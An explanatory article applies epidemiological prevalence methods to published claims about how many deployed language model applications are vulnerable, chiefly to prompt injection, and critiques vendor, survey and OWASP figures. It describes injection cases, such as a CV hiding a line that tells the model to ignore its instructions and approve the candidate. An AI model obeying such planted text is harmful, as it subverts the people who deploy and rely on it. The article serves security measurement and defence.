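# Estimating how common vulnerabilities are in deployed language model applications

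## What a prevalence figure claims and how a test distorts it

A language model application is a deployed product or service that passes input to a large language model and uses the model's output. It includes the model, the developer's prompts, the data sources that feed it and any tools it can call, such as an email account or a database. Customer service chatbots, coding assistants and programs that sort job applications are examples. Security companies and researchers publish figures for the share of such applications that an attacker could subvert. Epidemiologists call this kind of share a prevalence. They have long estimated prevalence with imperfect tests, and their arithmetic applies to software with little change.

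### The application and its model

Most of these figures concern prompt injection, which is text from a user or an outside source that makes the application follow instructions its developer did not intend. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses a model to score whether CVs meet a job's requirements, and the system adds each CV to the model's prompt. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the attack has worked without the candidate having access to the recruiter's system.

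The attack works because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as a single text and predicts what should come next. Nothing in that process marks the recruiter's text as an instruction and the CV as material to be read. David C attributes the vulnerability to the application, because the developer joined trusted and untrusted text in one prompt and then treated the answer as if a firm boundary separated them.

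The same model can therefore be part of both a vulnerable application and a sound one. If a program reads only text that its owner wrote, an outsider cannot insert the hidden line. Ordinary code around the model can also limit what it can do if it is fooled. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An email assistant built this way might still write a silly summary of a stranger's message, but it could not forward the owner's files to the stranger. Whether the silly summary makes the assistant "vulnerable" depends on the definition, which may well differ between surveys.

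An application can also be vulnerable even when its model behaves correctly, because the code around the model has the same flaws as any other code. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned language model components. The most common weaknesses were old ones, with code injection appearing 24 times, and command injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data 22 times each. Two of the researchers classified a random sample of 100 of the advisories about packages used in language model systems and found prompt injection in 18.

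Prompt injection differs from these ordinary flaws in ways that affect measurement. Developers can prevent SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by using queries that separate commands from data. David C argues that prompt injection may never have as complete a fix. An ordinary flaw is also usually either present or absent in a given version of the code, but a model's output varies from run to run, so the same injected line can fail four times and succeed on the fifth. A survey therefore has to specify how many attempts the attacker gets (the attempt budget) for "vulnerable" to have a definite meaning.

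The two sorts of flaw often occur together. Of the 18 advisories that involved prompt injection, Shifat and colleagues also labelled ten as improper output handling, where the software used the model's output without checking it. In one of these, the attacker's text altered what the model passed to a tool, and the tool then executed it. A survey that reports only "vulnerable applications" could count this product together with the recruiter's CV sorter and a service that did not require a password.

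### A share of a named population at a named time

Prevalence is a proportion, and *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter from Oregon State University, explains that everyone in the numerator of a proportion must also appear in the denominator. The numerator is all current cases, however long ago they arose, and the denominator is the whole population at the specified time. "Of the customer service chatbots on the websites of Dutch banks on 1 March, 20% were vulnerable to prompt injection" has the right form. "20% of AI apps are vulnerable" does not, because it gives no date and doesn't specify which applications are in the denominator.

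The 18 in 100 from the GitHub advisories is a share of disclosed flaws, whereas a prevalence is a share of deployed applications. A flawed product produces the same advisory whether a hundred similar products are sound or none are. Converting the figure to a prevalence would require knowing how many deployed applications use the affected packages, in which versions, and how many more have flaws that nobody has reported.

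Prevalence can be measured on a single day (point prevalence) or over a period such as a quarter (period prevalence), in which case it counts every application that was vulnerable at any time in that period. For a fixed population, period prevalence can never be lower than point prevalence on any day in the period, and it will be much higher if applications become vulnerable and stop being vulnerable as developers change prompts and swap models.

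Incidence, unlike prevalence, counts only the new cases over a period, among those that were not cases at the start. Prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by the time a case lasts. Suppose that in a stable population of 1,000 applications, ten become vulnerable each month and developers take twenty months on average to repair one. About 200 will then be vulnerable at any moment, a prevalence of 20%. If the average repair time falls to ten months, prevalence falls to 10% even though developers are introducing flaws at the same rate as before. The textbook chapter gives a medical example in which prevalence rose instead. HIV prevalence increased from the late 1990s while new infections held steady, because treatment kept patients alive for longer. A change in the prevalence of vulnerable applications could likewise reflect a change in either incidence or duration, so anyone who wants to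 know whether developers are building better products needs the incidence.

Counts of attacks measure something different, and the gap can be very wide. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranking of the main risks to language model applications. For the August 2026 edition, it combined a vote of practitioners with a record of incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the ranking by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the vote carried three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. The record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranked first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on the incidents alone.

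Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low incident count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the incident record cannot confirm it. The count would also be low if few attackers had tried, if victims had not noticed, or if the databases mostly record faults in software packages and seldom those in running services. An incident count changes with the effort of attackers and the diligence of reporters, even if the prevalence stays at 20%.

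Prevalence also doesn't measure harm. A survey counts the CV sorter and an assistant with full access to a company's payment system as one vulnerable application each. As David C puts it, the worst an attacker can do through an injected prompt is whatever they could do with direct access to the application's tools. Ten vulnerable applications with powerful tools may therefore matter more than two hundred with no tools.

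### True state and test result

A surveyor sees only test results, not which applications are actually vulnerable. The test might be an automated scanner that sends a fixed set of attacks, a week of work by a specialist, or a questionnaire to developers. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, use "test" for any means of classifying individuals. Every test misses some vulnerable applications and flags some sound ones. A scanner can raise a false alarm, for instance, when the program that judges the replies mistakes a polite refusal for compliance.

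A two-by-two table compares the test result with whether each application is actually vulnerable. For example, 200 applications in a population of 1,000 might be vulnerable, and a test might flag 70% of those and clear 90% of the rest.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 140 | 80 | 220 |
| Cleared by the test | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

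The test flags 140 of the 200 vulnerable applications, so its sensitivity, the probability that it flags a vulnerable application, is 70%. It clears 720 of the 800 applications that are not vulnerable, so its specificity, the probability that it clears an application that is not vulnerable, is 90%. True prevalence is the share of the population that meets the definition, here 20%. Apparent prevalence is the share of tested applications that the test flags, here 22%.

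The measured 22% is close to the true prevalence of 20%, but only by luck, because the 60 vulnerable applications the test missed nearly offset the 80 sound ones it wrongly flagged. These errors still affect the results for individual applications. Of the 220 flagged applications, 80 (36%) are sound, so their developers receive a warning but have nothing to fix. The owners of the 60 missed applications receive a clean result even though their products are vulnerable.

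Predictive values come from reading the table across its rows. The positive predictive value is the probability that a flagged application is vulnerable, here 140 of 220, or 64%. The negative predictive value is the probability that a cleared application is sound, here 720 of 780, or 92%. People easily confuse positive predictive value with specificity. A test with 90% specificity would be right about nine in ten of the applications it flags only if vulnerable applications were more common than they are in this population.

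### How the distortion moves

The flagged applications consist of the vulnerable ones that the test catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake. As a formula:

apparent prevalence = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

With 70% sensitivity and 90% specificity this comes to 0.10 + 0.60 × true prevalence. Here is the same test on five populations of 1,000 applications:

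| True prevalence | Applications flagged | Apparent prevalence | Share of flagged applications that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | 130 | 13% | 73% |
| 20% | 220 | 22% | 36% |
| 25% | 250 | 25% | 30% |
| 60% | 460 | 46% | 9% |

When vulnerable applications are rare, false alarms outnumber missed cases and the raw figure is too high. This test would report a prevalence of 10% even if no application were vulnerable. The raw figure is too low when vulnerable applications are common, because missed cases then outnumber false alarms. The errors cancel only at a true prevalence of 25%, and a surveyor cannot tell from the raw count whether a population has that prevalence.

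The test also makes differences in prevalence look smaller. If developers halved the true prevalence from 20% to 10%, the apparent prevalence would fall only from 22% to 16%, and a reader would conclude that prevalence had fallen by about a quarter.

A more sensitive test can give a less accurate raw figure. Habibzadeh and colleagues simulated a test with a sensitivity of 93%, keeping the true prevalence at 20% and the specificity at about 90%, as in the worked example. Across 200,000 simulated samples of 300 people each, the mean apparent prevalence was 27%. Their test misses far fewer cases than the one in the worked example, so fewer missed cases offset its false alarms. A raw figure close to the true prevalence is therefore no evidence that the test was good.

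Predictive value also changes with the population. Habibzadeh and colleagues set the accuracy of their test using a hypothetical trial of 75 people with the disease and 150 without. Of the 85 positive results, 70 were correct, or 82%. In the simulated population, where a fifth of the people are ill rather than a third, only 70% of the same test's positive results are correct. If a vendor tries out a scanner on a collection rich in vulnerable applications and advertises the share of its alerts that proved correct, that figure will not hold for an ordinary customer.

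Surveys that look for many kinds of flaw at once can also overstate prevalence, as can medical panels that test one sample for many strains of a disease. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* describes a simulation in which each component of the panel had a specificity of 99.75%, yet the apparent prevalence was higher than the true one for most strains. When a survey counts an application as vulnerable if any check reports a flaw, the false positives add up. Twenty checks with the same specificity and independent errors would flag nearly 5% of sound applications.

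Real surveys can also underestimate prevalence. For a tapeworm in Poland, *A framework for the design, implementation, and evaluation of output-based surveillance systems* gives an apparent prevalence of 16.5% and a corrected, true prevalence of 18.64%. The correction (the Rogan–Gladen estimator) inverts the formula above and needs trustworthy values for sensitivity and specificity. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, found that reporting apparent prevalence was still standard practice among epidemiologists, although methods for correcting it were well established.

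### Four questions for any figure

A reader who meets the statement that 22% of applications are vulnerable can put four questions to it.

1. What counted as vulnerable? The answer should name the kind of flaw, the attacker's position and the number of attempts, and should say whether a misleading summary was enough or some forbidden action had to follow.
2. Who was in the population, and when? "Applications" might mean every chatbot on the public web, one vendor's customers or the packages in a code repository.
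3. How was the sample drawn? Companies that pay for a security test may differ from companies that do not, in either direction.
4. How good was the test? Without its sensitivity and specificity, 22% is the share of applications that a test flagged, and with a specificity of 78% it could have come from a population in which every application was sound.

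## Where published figures come from

Headlines present many different counts as the share of AI systems that are vulnerable. One security vendor counts customers with outdated software packages, another counts security staff's answers to a questionnaire, and a public database lists the flaws people have reported to it. Some of these counts involve no test of a language model application. Readers need a figure's numerator and denominator to judge what it can support, and one widely repeated figure is given without either.

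### A figure with no traceable study

Several security websites state that 73% of production AI deployments are vulnerable to prompt injection. *Prompt injection explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, reports that security audits found prompt injection in over 73% of the deployments they assessed. It attributes the figure to OWASP but names no document. OWASP's entry on the subject in its 2025 list, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, covers the vulnerability, countermeasures and attack scenarios, but contains neither the 73% figure nor any other estimate of prevalence.

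Other websites attribute the number to different sources. SoftwareSeni cites a 2026 audit by the network equipment company Cisco, and AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) cites Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026*. *The Hidden Attack Surface*, an article about AI agents, credits the security company HiddenLayer, while AppSec Santa's *AI Security Statistics* credits SQ Magazine. *Security Challenges in AI Adoption in 2026*, by the security consultancy IOActive, gives "73%+ of tested LLM deployments" and cites an article by the vendor Obsidian Security.

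The web address in IOActive's source list belongs to Obsidian Security's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*, which has a different title from the article IOActive cites. It includes a sentence much like Vectra AI's, also credited to OWASP, but with no percentage, only the claim that prompt injection appears "consistently" across the deployments that audits assess. Obsidian Security may have revised both the title and the text, so an earlier version could have included the percentage.

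Websites also use the 73% figure to mean different things. *The Hidden Attack Surface* uses it first for the share of AI agents on which one particular attack worked, then for the share of production deployments with any exploitable vulnerability, and later for the share of production systems vulnerable to prompt injection. SoftwareSeni quotes a similar number, 73.2%, as the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that succeed) in controlled studies before layered defences were added. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it makes it easy to confuse attempts with deployments.

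Writers may also have mixed up their sources. Immediately after the 73%, Vectra AI cites Cisco's 2026 report for the shares of organisations that plan to deploy AI agents and that feel ready to do so securely. SoftwareSeni cites Vectra AI for a different number, so its writer probably knew some of Vectra AI's material and could have attached the Cisco credit to the 73% by mistake. The 73% may equally have come from Cisco, in which case Vectra AI is wrong to credit OWASP.

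None of these trails leads to a study that produced the 73% figure. That is not evidence that anyone made it up, since an auditing firm could have found prompt injection in 73% of its engagements and published the result on a page that has since disappeared. But without the study, nobody can tell what counted as a case or what tests were used.

Even if the study turned up, it might support only a narrow claim. It would probably cover only organisations that commission audits, and an auditor could record prompt injection for anything from the theft of customer records to a single ignored instruction. The number of audits would matter too. Eleven deployments out of 15 make 73%, and so do 730 out of 1,000. If the audited deployments were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 48% to 89% in the small study and from about 70% to 76% in the large one. (A 95% confidence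 interval comes from a procedure that captures the true share in about 95% of repeated samples.)

A range of 50% to 84% often appears alongside the 73% figure, and its denominator has changed in retelling. Vectra AI presents it as a range of attack success rates that depend on the system's configuration and the number of attempts. IOActive first repeats it as a success rate against unprotected systems, but says in its conclusion that prompt injection succeeds against 50 to 84% of unprotected systems, which turns a share of attempts into a share of systems. Across ten applications, an attack success rate of 50% could mean that each one fails against half of the attempts, in which case all ten are vulnerable, or that five always fail and five never do, in which case only half are vulnerable.

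### Customer telemetry

Vendors that monitor their customers' systems can publish figures with a much clearer origin. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses data that the company's cloud security platform collected from the production environments of more than 1,200 customer organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Of the organisations with AI packages, 81% had at least one known vulnerability in them, up from 62% in the company's 2024 report. A package is ready-made code that developers install rather than write themselves, and a known vulnerability is one that has already been disclosed.

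Orca Security describes its 81% figure in two ways. The executive summary refers to at least one known "High" vulnerability, while the list of key findings refers to at least one of any severity. "High" is a band on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Both descriptions can be true only if nearly every organisation with a known flaw has a highly rated one. That is possible, because the average score in the data is 8.79 and 74% of the organisations have at least one flaw rated 9 or above. But readers need to know which description applied in each year to compare the 81% with the earlier 62%.

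The unit in both versions is the organisation, so a company with one outdated package on one server counts the same as a company with hundreds. The denominator is also broader than the report's title suggests. The most common package, used by 82.5% of the organisations with AI packages, is scikit-learn, a library for older kinds of machine learning. Orca Security notes that its package data include "incidental enterprise adoption". A retailer that forecasts sales with scikit-learn could therefore be among the 81% without running a language model application.

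The phrase "at least one" has a large effect on the result. Suppose that each package has a 3% chance of containing a known flaw, independently of the others. An organisation with a single package then has a 3% chance of being counted. With *n* packages, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.97 multiplied by itself *n* times, which gives:

share of organisations with at least one flaw = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

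| Packages per organisation | Organisations with at least one flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 32 | 62% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 55 | 81% |
| 100 | 95% |

In the table, 78% of organisations with 50 packages each have a flaw, although 97% of the packages are clean. An increase in the number of packages could also explain the change between the two reports. If the typical organisation had gone from 32 packages to 55, with the chance of a flaw in each staying at 3%, the share of organisations with a flaw would have risen from 62% to 81%. The same rise would have occurred if organisations had kept 50 packages and the chance of a flaw in each had gone from 1.9% to 3.3%. Orca Security itself says that AI software's dependency tree has become deeper, so at least part of the rise may come from the number of packages.

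Flaws in real packages are not independent. An organisation that neglects one update probably neglects others, so flaws cluster in some organisations, and the share of organisations with at least one is lower than the formula predicts. If 3% of all packages are flawed and every organisation has 50, the average is 1.5 flawed packages per organisation. That could mean that 3% of organisations have only flawed packages and the rest have none, or that every organisation has one or two. The share of packages that are flawed therefore cannot be calculated from the share of organisations that have one, or vice versa.

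The figure also counts only known vulnerabilities. When a researcher publishes a flaw in a popular package, thousands of organisations are added to the numerator overnight without having changed anything, because the platform can now check for a flaw that was already there. A period of intense bug hunting can therefore raise the figure while the software is improving.

Orca Security also reports that 99.9% of the alerts for which a fix exists remain unpatched. The meaning of this figure depends on whether an alert stays in the count after the customer installs the fix. If it is removed, nearly all remaining alerts will be unpatched however quickly customers work. A better measure of customers' diligence would be the share of alerts they fix within, say, thirty days of the alert opening.

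Telemetry is also limited to what the vendor's tools can detect. The ten most common models in Orca Security's data are all OpenAI models running on Microsoft's Azure service. Orca Security explains that Anthropic's Claude is missing because customers often reach it by routes that do not produce the same signal. The same limitation could affect a count of vulnerable applications, because applications the platform cannot recognise are left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

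Some telemetry records missing protections rather than flaws. According to Orca Security, 57% of organisations that use Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for running models, have not configured its guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs. An organisation without these guardrails may use another company's filter or run an application that never reads untrusted text. An organisation with them may still be vulnerable, because attackers can sometimes get past a filter. To estimate prevalence from the 57%, researchers would have to attack a sample of applications with and without guardrails and measure how often the attacks succeeded in each group.

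The 81% figure supports the claim that most of Orca Security's customers with machine learning packages have known flaws to deal with, and a security manager can act on that. It doesn't measure how many of their chatbots would obey a hidden instruction, because nobody tested the chatbots for that.

### Findings from penetration tests

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report the weaknesses they find. This is much closer to a test for prompt injection than a list of installed packages is. However, testing companies often publish figures about the weaknesses rather than the applications. *Security Gaps Plague AI Deployment as AI Adoption Accelerates* (Breaker Rolfe, 2025) reports that testers at the company Cobalt rated 32% of the vulnerabilities they found in language model penetration tests as high or critical risk, and that customers had fixed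 only 21% of those.

Cobalt's 32% is the percentage of findings that were serious, and it is consistent with very different percentages of applications having a serious flaw. Suppose Cobalt had tested 100 applications and reported 100 findings, 32 of them serious. If each serious finding was in a different application, 32% of the applications had a serious flaw. If four applications had eight serious findings each, only 4% did. If Cobalt had instead reported 1,000 findings, 320 of them serious, every application could have had at least three serious findings.

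The share of serious findings also depends on how many minor ones testers record. A tester who records 32 serious and 68 minor findings gets 32%. A more thorough colleague who examines the same applications and adds 100 minor findings gets 16%. The published figure halves even though the applications are no safer. It can also rise if the company tells its testers to stop recording cosmetic problems.

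Cobalt's 32% is a share of findings, so an application without any findings doesn't affect it. If Cobalt tested a thousand sound applications next year, the figure would stay the same, whereas a prevalence would fall. A serious finding may also be an ordinary flaw, such as a badly protected login page, rather than prompt injection.

The repair figure is easier to use. If 32 of every 100 findings were serious and customers had fixed 21% of those, about 25 of the 100 were serious and still open. The 21% would be easier to interpret if it came with the age of the findings, because customers have had little time to fix recent ones.

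Testing companies could publish a prevalence among their customers with little extra work, because they already know how many applications they tested and in which ones a prompt injection succeeded. The apparent prevalence would be the share of tested applications with a successful injection. It would cover only applications whose owners had paid for a test, and it would depend on how many days the testers had, but its denominator would at least be a number of applications.

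### Surveys of practitioners

Some figures come from surveying security staff instead of testing applications. Kiteworks' *AI Security Threats Surge* reports a survey in which prompt injection was the top threat at 76%, followed by vulnerable code written by language models at 66% and jailbreaking (getting a model to disregard its safety rules) at 65%. On this basis, Kiteworks calls prompt injection the most prevalent threat organisations face.

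The figures appear to come from *State of AI-Native Application Security 2025*, a report by the software company Harness. TechNadu's *AI-Native App Boom Creates Security Blind Spots and Major Security Risks* describes that report as a survey of 500 security practitioners. It gives a similar result, that three quarters of enterprises have already experienced prompt injection, along with problems from vulnerable code and jailbreaking. If both accounts describe the same answers, TechNadu presents them as a record of events, while the other account presents them as a ranking of threats. Determining which is right would require the wording of the survey question.

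A survey respondent who reports experiencing prompt injection might mean that an attacker stole data, that a filter blocked a suspicious message, or that a colleague tricked the company's chatbot during a demonstration. A blocked message is evidence that the application resisted that attack. A survey that counts blocked messages as experiences of prompt injection could report a higher figure for organisations with better monitoring, because they notice more attempts.

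The unit is again larger than an application. A respondent whose employer runs 28 applications can answer yes if any one of them has had an incident. If each application independently had a 5% chance of an incident, 76% of such employers would have at least one to report. Respondents may also be unaware of some applications their employer runs. TechNadu reports that some practitioners in the same survey had no method for identifying where their organisation used language models, so they could hardly say what share of those uses was vulnerable.

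Other surveys give very different results. In Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025), 15% of respondents reported a security incident related to generative AI in the past year. Those incidents included data leakage and biased outputs as well as prompt injection, so at most 15% reported a prompt injection incident. AI for Orgs states that 77% of enterprises reported an AI-related security incident in 2025. Lakera's figure is low even though the company sells protection against prompt injection, which suggests that vendors do not inflate every figure. Differences in the question, the period and the choice of respondents could each account for much of the gap.

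Surveys also ask what people expect, and later writers sometimes treat the answers as observations. A table in IOActive's article has a column headed "Documented Exposure Rate". Its entry for data leakage is that 50% of organisations expect a breach through AI tools within 12 months. Its entry for the misuse of AI agents is a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications will include agents by the end of 2026. The first figure reports an expectation and the second predicts how common a product feature will be, so neither documents exposure to an attack.

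Practitioners' answers are the right evidence for some questions. TechNadu reports that 63% of Harness's respondents believe AI-native applications are more susceptible to threats than traditional ones. If so, that belief is common among the people surveyed and may affect what they buy. A survey of the same people could also show how many organisations have a list of their language model applications, which a sampling plan would need.

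### Incident records

For the 2026 edition of its list, OWASP compared a vote by practitioners with recorded incidents. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and in the final list, but twelfth in the incident record, according to a co-lead of the list in RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026).

According to RockCyber, the record draws on the CVE catalogue of publicly disclosed software flaws, GitHub's security advisories, the open-source vulnerability database OSV, and AIAAIC, which records harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, a founder of the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the project built automatic classifiers to sort the records. About one in seven incidents (1,075 of 7,714) lacked the detail needed for sorting, and these may differ from the rest. A victim who saw a chatbot behave strangely may be less able to describe the cause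 than a developer who found a faulty line of code, so prompt injection may be over-represented among the incidents OWASP left out. The classifiers, like any test, also make errors.

ReversingLabs also reports that the vote kept three quarters of the weight because the list is a consensus product and the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgment. The record's quarter of the weight was enough to move an entry when the vote and the record were far apart. Even so, the weights do not obviously explain why prompt injection came first. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection, first in the vote and twelfth in the record, would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75, and an entry ranked second in both would have beaten it with a score of 2. OWASP may have combined scores rather than ranks. Invicti says prompt injection kept its place mainly because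 of what OWASP calls a "defense effect".

OWASP argues that defenders' efforts keep the count of recorded vulnerabilities low, and concludes, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, that the count understates the risk. RockCyber attributes the low count to how CVE records work. Each record describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product, but prompt injection often has no version number or patch, and the vendor may not agree that anything is broken. The databases therefore undercount prompt injection even if nobody is defending against it.

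If defences stop most attacks, the low count may mean that many applications are fairly hard to subvert. But the count is compatible with any prevalence if the databases have no suitable place for prompt injection. Both explanations could be partly true. Wilson told ReversingLabs that prompt injection is unavoidable and that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes it harder to accept that defences alone explain the low count. Defences that limit the damage could still keep incidents rare while leaving the applications open to injection.

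Under-reporting can reverse which type of vulnerability appears more common. Suppose attackers succeed with 1,000 prompt injections in a year and exploit 200 ordinary code flaws. Victims notice one in ten injections and report one in five of those, so 20 reach a database. Code flaws leave clearer traces and fit the database's forms, so half of them, or 100, are recorded. The database has five times as many code flaws as prompt injections, although prompt injections were five times as common. If victims noticed twice as many injections, the recorded number would double with no change in the attacks.

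RockCyber gives a measure of how well the vote and the record agree, a Cohen's kappa of 0.20. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. If two judges sorted risks into "major" and "minor" and would agree on half of them by chance, a kappa of 0.20 would mean they agreed on 60%. The 90% confidence interval for OWASP's kappa runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with anything from slightly worse than chance to moderate agreement. RockCyber concludes that the score reflects OWASP's categories rather than the quality of its experts.

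Sources also differ on how many people voted. Invicti and ReversingLabs refer to hundreds of practitioners, and OWASP (2026) refers to contributions from hundreds of experts, but RockCyber puts the expert survey at roughly 29 people. The larger number may include everyone who helped write or review the list. With 29 voters, a few people with similar jobs could noticeably affect the order.

Neither the vote nor the record uses deployed applications as its denominator, so neither gives a prevalence. A ranking gives only an order, so prompt injection could be first on the list whether its prevalence is 5% or 95%. The record can establish that particular failures have happened, which may matter more than a percentage to a developer deciding what to guard against.

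### Counts of attacks

Researchers can directly count the traces that attackers leave. Khodayari and colleagues (2026) looked for injected instructions on web pages, and another 2026 study found them in about 1% of roughly 200,000 résumés. These figures have proper denominators, but they count pages and résumés rather than applications. They measure how often people try to influence a model that might read their text.

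The résumé figure suggests how often a CV sorter will receive a résumé with a hidden instruction. If 1% of résumés contain one and an employer receives 300, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so nearly every busy sorter will receive one. The figure doesn't measure how often the attack works, because it would be 1% whether every sorter obeyed the instruction or none did.

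Attacks can be rare even when many applications are vulnerable. Applicants may stop hiding instructions in their résumés once employers have fixed their sorters, but attacks could also be rare because hardly anyone has discovered that the sorters are easy to fool. Counting these résumés over time would not show which explanation is right without a separate test of the sorters.

Counts of attacks also depend on where researchers look. Vectra AI reports that 2.6% of posts on Moltbook, a network for AI agents, contained hidden injected instructions. This is more than double the share of résumés that contained them, but the two groups of writers have little in common. SoftwareSeni estimates that indirect injection, where the instructions arrive in outside content such as a web page or email, makes up over 55% of attacks, while AppSec Santa puts the share at over 80%. Researchers who collect messages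 typed into chatbots will find mostly direct attacks, while those who scan web pages will find only indirect ones.

Growth rates also don't show how common a problem is. According to SoftwareSeni, Google's Threat Intelligence Group found 32% more malicious indirect injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, in scans of about 3 billion web pages a month. That could be an increase from 100 pages to 132 or from 1 million to 1.32 million. Detection may also have improved over those months. The increase is some evidence that attackers' interest is growing, but the number of pages would be more useful for judging how much of the web an application can safely read.

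Some large published counts may not measure attacks on deployed products. IOActive cites a dataset of more than 461,640 prompt injection submissions as confirmation that attackers are using the technique at scale. But such submissions can come from competitions or practice systems, whose organisers invite people to attack them. Without knowing where the submissions came from, a reader cannot tell how many targeted deployed applications.

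Attack counts are most useful to survey planners as a source of realistic test material, because they show which kinds of text an application is likely to receive. Testing a sorter with the kind of line that real applicants hide gives a more relevant result than testing it with an exotic laboratory attack. To estimate prevalence, the surveyor still has to choose a set of sorters and test them. The last column of the table lists what each figure would need to become a prevalence estimate.

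| Published figure | Numerator | Denominator | Needed for a prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% of production deployments | Deployments with prompt injection, definition unknown | Unknown, possibly audited deployments | The original study, with its case definition, sample, date and test |
| Orca Security, 81% | Organisations with at least one known flaw in an AI package | Orca Security customers with AI packages | A list of their language model applications and a test of each |
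| Cobalt, 32% | Findings rated high or critical | All findings in language model penetration tests | The number of applications tested and the number with a successful prompt injection |
| Kiteworks, 76% | Respondents who named or reported prompt injection | Security practitioners who answered | The wording of the question and tests of the respondents' applications |
| Lakera, 15% | Respondents who reported a generative AI incident in the past year | All respondents | The number of applications behind each answer and tests of those applications |
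| OWASP, twelfth place | Recorded prompt injection incidents | 6,639 classifiable incidents | A population of deployed applications and a test that does not depend on victims' reports |
| Injected instructions on web pages | Pages with injected instructions | Pages examined | The applications that read such pages and how they respond |
| Injected instructions in résumés, about 1% | Résumés with injected instructions | About 200,000 résumés | The CV sorters in use and the share that obey |

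## Deciding what counts as a vulnerable application

Before testing applications, a surveyor needs a case definition, a written rule for which applications count as vulnerable, to whom and under what conditions. The choice of rule can change the count greatly. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,888 vulnerability records for 230 open-source components of AI software. Five security researchers worked out how an attacker would exploit each flaw and whether the attack required a language model. It did in 41 cases. Another 75 flaws were in software built around language models, but an attacker could exploit them without the model, for instance by supplying a file that runs hidden code when the program loads it. The other 2,772 had nothing to do with language models. Depending on the definition, the same records contain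 2,888, 116 or 41 AI vulnerabilities. The count of 41 also depends on the researchers' decision to exclude doubtful cases.

### Disagreement about what a vulnerability is

Institutions use very different criteria for what counts as vulnerable. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI systems. Most come from the way models learn from data rather than from mistakes in code, and developers can only partly patch many of them. Every application has some of the exposed parts, such as the context window, which holds the text the model works from. If having such a part were enough to make an application vulnerable, prevalence would be close to 100% without any testing. The report recommends clear criteria for cataloguing AI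 vulnerabilities, and security tests that allow for attacks that succeed only some of the time.

Companies that accept reports of flaws from outside researchers are much choosier. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which set out the flaws each vendor wants to hear about and may pay for. It found that 36% of the vendors had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Ten of the 14 mentions of prompt injection (71%) put it in scope, compared with three of 11 for jailbreaking (27%) and one of seven for hallucination (14%), where a model makes things up. These last three percentages cover only the few policies that take a position, not all 264 vendors.

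The vendors' reasons for refusing reports are more useful to a surveyor than the percentages. Google excludes jailbreaking partly because it affects only the user's own session, so the attacker is also the victim. Eight vendors exclude problems with too little demonstrable impact, and five exclude those that a researcher cannot reproduce reliably. A case definition must likewise specify who the attacker is, what harm must follow and how often the attack must work.

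OpenAI gives a different kind of reason for excluding some problems, which is that they "cannot be fixed directly". A prevalence survey should still count them, because an attacker can use a flaw whether or not its developer knows how to fix it. Excluding them may be sensible for a company deciding which reports to pay for.

### Misled, harmful and exploited

Published figures often don't distinguish between applications whose model can be misled, applications that can do harm when misled, and applications that someone has exploited. Suppose a tester can get 60 out of 100 email assistants to follow a stranger's instruction. Of those 60, 25 can also send files out of the mailbox without asking the owner, and criminals have stolen data through two of the 25. A report could call 60%, 25% or 2% of the assistants vulnerable. A company choosing an assistant probably needs the 25% figure, while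 the developer of the underlying model could learn more from the 60% figure. The 2% figure covers past attacks, and a survey of current prevalence would exclude an assistant that its developer has since repaired.

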